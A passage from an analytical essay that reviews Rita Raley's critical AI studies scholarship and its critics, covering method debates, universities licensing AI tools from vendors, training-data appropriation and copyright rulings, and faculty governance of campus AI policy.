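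This is stricter than the June introduction, which asked for technical knowledge but welcomed almost every approach. One drawback, which Offert and Raley acknowledge, is that findings about one model will probably be obsolete once someone makes a larger version. A field built on such findings could end up knowing a lot about models that nobody uses.

The faculty group led to UCSB's Center for the Humanities and Machine Learning, with Offert and Raley as co-directors. Its graduate researcher Owen Leonard, a former software engineer, surveyed American projects in the field in *The 2024 Critical AI Funding Landscape* (2024). Leonard used Raley and Rhee's definition to exclude the National Science Foundation's AI institutes, arguing that they ask how AI can do good but never whether it can. The exclusion is Leonard's own addition. Raley and Rhee praise artists who also try to improve AI, by pushing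 for fairer data sets and models.

Leonard recommended "technospecificity", which can start with writing "transformer-based language models are" instead of "AI is". (A transformer is the type of neural network behind GPT-2 and its successors.) Leonard also warned that funders' interest depended partly on an AI boom that might end. In 2024 the National Endowment for the Humanities had awarded $2.72 million to five new research centers, one of them under Colin Milburn at UC Davis. But in April 2025, even as the boom continued, DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, canceled a grant from the endowment to Lauren Goodlad of Rutgers University, according to UCHRI's *Lauren Goodlad*.

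The Center for the Humanities and Machine Learning launched in January 2025 with a lecture by Hannes Bajohr of UC Berkeley on the styles of AI-written text. Offert and Raley also discussed their books in progress, Offert's on image models and Raley's on language models. A graduate conference followed in March, and in May James Smithies spoke about open-source software for testing language models on historical archives.

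Its largest event so far was a conference in October 2026 called "Critical AI Studies?". The organizers, Leonard and Offert, said in the Center for the Humanities and Machine Learning's *Call for Contributions* that they were expanding on Raley and Rhee. They asked whether critical AI studies was a field and, if so, what its object and methods were. They warned humanities scholars against assuming that they have "a monopoly on interpretive practice". The schedule in the center's *Critical AI Studies?* listed thirteen talks, including James Dobson's "Technical Hermeneutics", and put Raley in charge of one of the five panels.

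### Three faults of method

Offert had already criticized the field's methods in *The Method of Critical AI Studies, A Propaedeutic* (2025), written with Ranjodh Singh Dhaliwal of the University of Basel. They included themselves in the criticism and thanked Raley for her thoughts. Both had written for Raley and Rhee's special issue.

Offert and Dhaliwal complain that critics conclude too much from single samples. A critic asks ChatGPT a question, gets a foolish answer and presents it as a discovery about generative AI, although the same question might get a good answer the next time. Some critics based arguments on image generators that drew hands with extra fingers, and those arguments failed when newer models drew hands correctly. Offert and Dhaliwal point out that Alan Turing was more careful in 1950. He predicted that by about 2000 an average questioner would have no more than a 70 percent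 chance of telling a computer from a person after five minutes. Checking that prediction requires running the test many times.

Raley and Rhee list some famous errors, such as a Tesla that mistook the side of a truck for the sky, but only as background to other scholars' work, and they draw no conclusions about how often AI fails. The objection applies better to "Borges and AI", where Raley and Samolsky relied on a single experiment with ChatGPT.

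Offert and Dhaliwal also think that critics depend on outdated theories of computation. The idea of the "black box" comes from cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century study of control in machines and living things. Critics who believe AI is a black box may think they can study it only by typing in prompts. Raley and Rhee agree with Offert and Dhaliwal here, since they want critics to look inside. But Offert and Dhaliwal go too far when they write that calling models black boxes could "not be further from the truth", since they admit in the next sentence that one can't easily tell from a network's weights what it does.

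Finally, Offert and Dhaliwal criticize a simple cause-and-effect model of harm, in which an algorithm always turns the same input into the same output, so one harmful output reveals a fault in the whole system. But language models give varying answers to the same input, and websites show different versions to different users. They suggest thinking of AI as a "pipeline", in which data and models keep flowing into one another.

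Raley and Rhee cite many books and articles on algorithmic discrimination without asking how the writers got from examples to general conclusions. But one work they cite, by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, has a good method. It compares the error rates of commercial face-analysis programs on more than a thousand photographs. Researchers can use the same approach on a system whose answers vary, if they ask each question enough times.

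Offert and Dhaliwal's most general charge, that the field has no shared method, is also their strongest against Raley and Rhee. The three literacies list what critics should know but give no guidance on what evidence would settle a disagreement. The scholars whose statements Raley and Rhee collected disagree a good deal. David Berry dismisses the idea that AIs are independent beings as magical thinking, while M. Beatrice Fazi wants to find out whether computation is a kind of thought in its own right. Raley and Rhee say that the field's concepts must stay "unsettled" because the technology keeps changing. That is reasonable for concepts, but less so for standards of evidence. Offert and Dhaliwal don't supply a method either, and leave the details "as an exercise to the reader".

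### What makes it critical

In *What's "Critical" about "Critical AI"?* (2026), Jennifer Sano-Franchini, who teaches writing at West Virginia University, objects to how the word "critical" is used in the field's name. She argues that people call it "critical" when a student merely checks a chatbot's answer for mistakes, which she considers functional literacy, the ability to make a product work. Following the Frankfurt School, the German social theorists who developed critical theory in the 1930s, she wants "critical" to mean examining the social order that produced the technology and trying to change it. She also argues that refusing to use AI must be an option.

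She doesn't discuss Raley and Rhee, but her question raises a problem for their position. If being critical means being close to the technology itself, OpenAI's engineers would be the most critical people. Sociocultural literacy meets part of Sano-Franchini's request, and Raley and Rhee hope for "a different way of living with AI". But they do not discuss refusal, which is hard to reconcile with a demand for hands-on work.

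She also challenges citizen NLP, Hua and Raley's idea that players of *AI Dungeon* took part in evaluating GPT-2. Like Raley in *Tactical Media*, she draws on Michel de Certeau. She concludes that people adapt products to their own purposes all the time, and that this is too ordinary to count as critical.

A drawback of her own standard is that whether a study counts as critical may depend on its conclusion. A careful study that found a chatbot helped students would have trouble qualifying. She also writes that these technologies "are not improving", which is false. Her concerns about pollution and exploited workers do not depend on that claim, and they become more pressing if better models lead to more use.

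Goodlad's version of the field is closer to Sano-Franchini's. Goodlad, a scholar of Victorian literature, edits a journal also called *Critical AI*. Raley is on its advisory board, according to Duke University Press' *Critical AI*, and its editors invite contributors to put "AI" in quotation marks. In the University of California Press interview *Putting Humanities in the Loop* (2026), Goodlad called "AI" a marketing label for statistical models that use enormous resources, and compared the companies behind them with the railroad and oil monopolies of the nineteenth century. Raley and Rhee share her interest in history and capitalism but give more space to how the models work.

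Goodlad also said that technology companies were trying to create "the perception" of very fast progress, and that she stood by almost every sentence of a 2024 special issue on chatbots. The progress is real, and models can now do much that they couldn't in 2024. Her arguments about monopoly and unpaid writers may still hold, but general claims about what chatbots cannot do go out of date quickly, which is a good reason to write about snapshots of the technology.

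The two versions also differ about language. Raley and Rhee wrote that a language model's training data, prompt and output are now so entangled that nobody can determine whose words they are or who is responsible for them. Goodlad starts from the speaker, who uses language because they want to be understood, and she thinks a model trained only on words has no such desire. Raley and Rhee have a good case about ownership, but responsibility is easier to settle, even in their example of GPT-4chan, a model trained on posts from a far-right message board. Although nobody could trace a particular sentence to one poster, somebody chose that board as training data and somebody released the model.

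## AI companies and the university

In 2024 Raley wrote about the companies that sell AI to universities in *AI and the University as a Service*, an essay with Matthew Kirschenbaum for *PMLA*, the journal of the Modern Language Association (MLA). It introduces a group of essays from a seminar at the MLA's 2024 convention. Kirschenbaum is a professor of English at the University of Maryland and serves on a task force on writing and AI that the MLA runs with an organization of writing teachers. In a 2023 *Atlantic* article, he had warned of a "textpocalypse", a flood of machine-written text.

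### The token "th"

Kirschenbaum and Raley argue that language models have changed what writing is. With a word processor, "the words you typed were (generally) the words you got", but a person using a language model types a request and gets words the model has calculated to be likely.

They use "th" to show how foreign this process is to anyone trained in literature. A model's tokens are often parts of words, and a common way to choose them is byte pair encoding. It starts with single characters, finds the two that most often appear side by side in a large body of text, and joins them into a new token. It then repeats this with the new token included until the vocabulary reaches the size the developers want, which was about 50,000 tokens for GPT-2. In English, "t" and "h" soon become "th", and a later round can join "th" to "e".

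No linguist had to decide that "th" was a unit, and Kirschenbaum and Raley suggest that "perhaps linguistic protocols have been eclipsed by arithmetic means". But "th" is a weak example, because it usually spells a single sound and any linguist would recognize it. Seth Perlow's *Generative Theories, Pretrained Responses* (2024), one of the essays printed with theirs, gives the stranger tokens "dv" and "ug".

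Even these show only how text gets into and out of a model. People can now get usable prose without choosing the words, which better supports the claim about writing. This would still be true if the model worked on single characters, as developers can make it do, though less efficiently. Kirschenbaum made this point in *How AI Is Changing Higher Education*, a November 2025 Chronicle of Higher Education forum by Mounk, Narayanan and colleagues, writing that models can produce "good-enough surrogates" for much of what people write for a salary or a grade.

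### Six responses

The essay then sorts the profession's responses to AI into six kinds. The authors call them "models", in a running joke on AI vocabulary.

- **Critique** exposes the badly paid work, environmental damage and business interests behind AI. The authors call its certainty that exposure will change things "enviable".
- **Engagement** means working out what to do in class. Much of this work falls on writing tutors and on instructors who don't set their own syllabi.
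- **Data work** looks for the books and articles in the training data. The authors would rather see public data collections than more lawsuits.
- **Experimentation** includes fine-tuning models, building small data sets and sabotaging the data that companies collect. Raley's work with Minh Hua on GPT-2 belongs here.
- **Evaluation** asks what makes a model's output good, which resembles a question critics have debated for centuries.
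- **Professional-managerial work** produces task forces, white papers and new degrees.

They include themselves in the last group. They complain that universities respond to AI with template reports that a machine could easily write. A later example is the University of Michigan's *AI Summit Explores Challenges and Opportunities* (2026), an article about a campus event called "Everything That Is Wrong About AI". According to a note at the top, staff wrote the article with help from U-M GPT, the university's own chatbot.

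### The university by subscription

"University as a Service" is modeled on "Software as a Service", in which a customer pays a recurring fee to use software instead of buying a copy. The vendor can change the product at any time, and a customer who stops paying loses access. In the university version, the institution provides the lecturers, content and degrees, while outside companies provide the technological infrastructure and support services and deliver the teaching. Kirschenbaum and Raley say that technology managers too often make the decisions alone, leaving academic officers to carry them out.

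Their examples include Google Workspace, Zoom and the course software Canvas, which all now have AI features. They also imagine a company offering to run the cameras in a university's lecture halls so that the university can comply with disability law. The company keeps the recordings, trains a language model on them, and later licenses the model to the same university. They don't cite a company that has done this. Their supporting case is West Virginia University, where an administrator suggested replacing language instructors with an app. This shows that someone was willing to replace teachers with software, but the university would not have been paying for a model trained on its own lectures.

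The authors see AI as a symptom of changes that began long before it. They write that if AI "didn't exist it would be necessary to invent it", because universities short of money were already outsourcing what they could. In a late note, they extend the point to the private security companies that universities hired during the campus protests of spring 2024.

Daniel Greene, who teaches information studies at Maryland, gives an economic explanation in *What Does AI Do?* (2026), an article for the American Association of University Professors. He uses the economist William Baumol's idea of "cost disease". Better machines let a factory worker make more washing machines, so the factory can pay higher wages. Universities have to raise wages too or lose their staff, but lecturers teach in much the same way as they did sixty years ago. Each student's education therefore gets more expensive, and administrators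 look for a technology that will lower the cost. In 2012 the University of Virginia's board tried to remove its president, partly because she lacked enthusiasm for massive online courses. The dispute didn't involve language models, which is good evidence that demand for such a technology existed before language-model products did.

But Kirschenbaum and Raley also write that nothing in their diagnosis depends on what the technology can do. That is hard to reconcile with their earlier claim that language models have "radically transformed" writing. University boards wanted cheaper teaching in 2012, but online courses did not let them do without lecturers. If language models can tutor and grade well, boards may get the cheaper teaching they wanted. The effect of this motive on universities therefore depends a great deal on what the models can do.

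*AI May Ruin the University as We Know It* (Kirschenbaum and Raley, 2024), published in the Chronicle on October 31, makes the same argument as the PMLA essay with a better example. The PMLA essay described an advertisement for Blackbox.AI from a social media account with about six thousand followers. The Chronicle essay opens with a promotion for Google's NotebookLM. The promotion's advice to students is to record their lectures, upload the recordings and read the summary. At the end of the week, they can have two artificial voices discuss a summary of the summaries. Google can put such a product in front of students much more easily because it already supplies many universities with email and documents.

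### Replies in PMLA

In *Inside and outside the Language Machines*, Aarthi Vadde of Duke University calls the essay's diagnosis of the university "airtight". She is less pessimistic about the classroom, where she thinks instructors can still shape whether and how students use AI.

In *Untimely Models*, Holly Dugan and Dolsy Smith, an English professor and a librarian at George Washington University, also accept the diagnosis, including its comparison with enclosure, the fencing off of common land for private profit. They compare AI with the book wheel, a revolving desk that let a Renaissance reader consult many books at once. It was proposed as a way to cope with the excess of printed books by helping people read more of them. Dugan and Smith recommend resisting through libraries, which already maintain open collections and contest restrictive licenses. This is more practical than anything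 in the essay they are answering, though they admit that publishers have also made libraries unwilling agents for their contracts.

Katherine Elkins of Kenyon College disagrees with Kirschenbaum and Raley most about the technology. Elkins (2024), in *A(I) University in Ruins*, describes progress in language models as "gradual and continuous", where they see a sudden break. She warns that critics often judge AI by an outdated model, and that a weakness in one model tends to disappear in the next. One anonymous reviewer of her work found it laughable to discuss reasoning in a language model at all. Her warning has held up well, and it also applies to Kirschenbaum and Raley's PMLA essay, which dismissed Blackbox.AI's promise to summarize videos as "snake oil", although models now do this routinely.

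Elkins wants humanities scholars to help evaluate models, as she did in an audit that gave leading chatbots ethical problems with no easy answer. But who controls the models is a separate question from how good they are. A university has more reason to depend on a vendor whose product works, so Kirschenbaum and Raley could accept everything Elkins says about progress and be more worried as a result.

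### Inappropriate AI

Raley wrote *Inappropriate AI* with Colin Milburn of UC Davis, whose ideas about play she and Hua had used in their account of citizen NLP. The essay began at a May 2024 conference of the University of California Humanities Research Institute, according to Fisher's *Introduction* to the institute's series in which it appeared. It cites a preprint of October 24, 2025, so it was finished in late October 2025 at the earliest.

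In *Inappropriate AI*, Milburn and Raley start from the premise that generative AI systems are "appropriation machines", which developers build from text, images and data that other people made. Milburn and Raley don't say this is always illegal, since some of the material is in the public domain and some uses are fair. Court documents showed that Meta had trained models on millions of books and articles from Library Genesis, a pirate library.

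This accurately describes how companies train language models, but it is less clearly an objection. Perlow had asked how training differs in principle from reading books in a library and leaving with what one has learned. The best answer is that a reader does not then sell the results to millions of people, including those who wrote the books. That is a complaint about the company's power, and someone can make it without objecting to learning from other people's work.

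Milburn and Raley themselves raise a similar difficulty when they compare the courts' reasoning with Michel de Certeau's remark that everyday life works by "poaching" on other people's property. Raley had used de Certeau in *Tactical Media* to describe artists with little power, but the poachers in this case are among the richest companies in the world.

The next premise is that academic research is an indispensable part of the training data. Most of Library Genesis is academic, and a chatbot that answers factual questions needs reliable facts. This shows that companies took academic work, but not how much a model would lose without it. Training two otherwise identical models, one without academic texts, and comparing their answers could measure the loss, but Milburn and Raley cite no such test. They also count research that reaches a model "in digested form" through journalism or Wikipedia,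 which makes the premise easier to defend but extends it to a large share of all factual writing. Universities' other contributions are easier to establish. They did much of the early AI research, largely with public money, and they train the people AI companies hire.

Universities then pay to license the result. The essay's example is California State University (CSU), which in February 2025 announced a package of AI tools for all its students, faculty and staff. The ChatGPT part cost $16.9 million through July 2026, according to a California Legislature analysis of Senate Bill 928. Milburn and Raley write that universities buy such tools "at a premium", but CSU has roughly 460,000 students, so it paid about $2 a month for each, a tenth of the price of an individual ChatGPT Plus subscription. The low price is still consistent with their larger worry, because OpenAI could raise it once courses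 depended on ChatGPT.

CSU's chancellor, Mildred García, said the plan would "elevate our students' educational experience across all fields of study" and prepare graduates for an economy driven by AI. She also called the adoption "equitable". Equity is the strongest part of the case for the plan, because without a campus license, students who can afford a subscription get better tools than those who can't. Avinash Collis wrote in the forum by Mounk and colleagues that by some estimates around 90 percent of college students use generative AI in their coursework. Milburn and Raley call the chancellor's statement "marketing vernacular" and do not answer the point about equity.

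HSJ Chronicle's *Cal State Faculty Seek Protections as Campuses Test AI Tools* reports that CSU's faculty union backed a state bill to prevent AI from replacing professors, counselors and coaches.

The last premise is about the word "appropriate", which universities often use in their AI rules. The University of California made "appropriateness" the first of its AI principles in 2021, and Michigan, Massachusetts and Caltech have used similar language. The word comes from a Latin verb meaning "make one's own". Milburn and Raley argue that rules about appropriate use give an impression of control while distracting from the appropriation that produced the models.

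The shared root is a pun, but it isn't evidence about the policies. A rule against pasting medical records into a chatbot is useful regardless of who wrote the training data. The authors are more convincing about Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. After Grok praised Hitler in July 2025, xAI removed "inappropriate posts" and blamed recently prioritized data, not the underlying model. In this case the word did help a company avoid responsibility, because its engineers had chosen that data.

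### Two rulings and a settlement

The essay discusses two American rulings from June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup found that training a model on books was highly transformative and looked like fair use, provided the company had obtained them legally. Anthropic had downloaded many of the books from pirate libraries. In September it agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case, without admitting wrongdoing. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors had not shown enough harm to the market for their books. He added that training on copyrighted work without permission would be illegal in many circumstances.

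Milburn and Raley report these limits accurately, but they give the settlement a lot of weight, saying it has shaken the industry's confidence that it may train on anything it finds. Under Alsup's reasoning, Anthropic's legal problem was the piracy, and a company that bought its books would owe their authors nothing more. Chhabria's reasoning is more favorable to authors, but probably not to most academics. Journals rarely pay for articles, so a professor would find it hard to show lost income.

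European courts disagreed that November about whether a model contains copies of the works it was trained on. The High Court in London held that Stability AI's image generator was not an infringing copy of Getty Images' photographs, because it did not store them. A Munich court held that OpenAI's models had memorized German song lyrics and that this counted as copying.

### What would replace the licenses

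Milburn and Raley reject the idea of seeking better contracts that would pay universities for the research used to train AI models. They argue that this "would simply concede to the logic of appropriation" and treat knowledge as something to sell. They want universities to embrace "inappropriate AI" instead, meaning AI that nobody treats as the proper domain of the companies that sell it. Knowledge would move freely between fields and institutions, outside financial transactions. They say the long-term benefits would be "incalculable".

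Their remedy doesn't fit their complaint well. They object that companies use academic work "uncredited and uncompensated", but a better contract would provide compensation. In 2024 Kirschenbaum and Raley had criticized the "new copyright fundamentalism" of authors who respond to AI by asserting ownership, and Perlow called such responses reactionary. The later essay is consistent with these criticisms only if its real complaint is about control. They would then need to say who should control which models, and who would pay for the computers.

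The PMLA essay was more specific about data, proposing a public repository for language models modeled on HathiTrust, the digital library that research universities share. In the forum by Mounk and colleagues, Hollis Robbins suggested that universities build private AI systems on their own libraries and archives. But OpenAI could train on an open repository as easily as a university could, and a private system would still keep knowledge as property, owned by a university. A university could still run an openly available model on its own machines, which would at least free it from a vendor's contract renewals and unannounced changes.

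### Raley and university AI policy

Kirschenbaum and Raley wrote that people "holding on to faculty governance offices" might try to slow these developments, since every vendor contract is a negotiation, but that doing so was unlikely to be that simple. Raley was a vice-chair of UCSB's Academic Senate when they finished the essay and chair when it was published.

Her Senate and the administration have since formed a joint committee on academic uses of AI, which UC Santa Barbara announced in January 2026. The committee is meant to develop principles and policies for the campus. Its co-chairs are Timothy Sherwood, a computer scientist and dean, and Lisa Parks, a media scholar who wrote for the same series as Milburn and Raley. In December 2025 the Academic Council, where Raley represents Santa Barbara, endorsed a report on AI for the whole University of California. The UC Academic Senate's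 *Academic Council Minutes of Meeting* (2025) describe the report as a framework that puts faculty labor and Senate governance at the center of responsible work with AI. The minutes record the council's decision but no individual votes, so they are weak evidence of Raley's own view.

Raley has been more reserved as chair than as an essayist. In her July 2026 letter on the AI degree, in the UCSB Academic Senate newsletter, she does not mention AI licenses. She defends peer review and academic freedom at some length, but against the federal government.

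The office may not give her much power over licenses. Universities often exclude faculty senates and unions from critical decisions about technology, according to an AAUP report cited in Academe Blog's *From the Editor* (2026). Greene writes in the AAUP article that shared governance "rarely touches the budget". A senate can therefore approve every course in an AI degree but have little say over which company's chatbot the students use.
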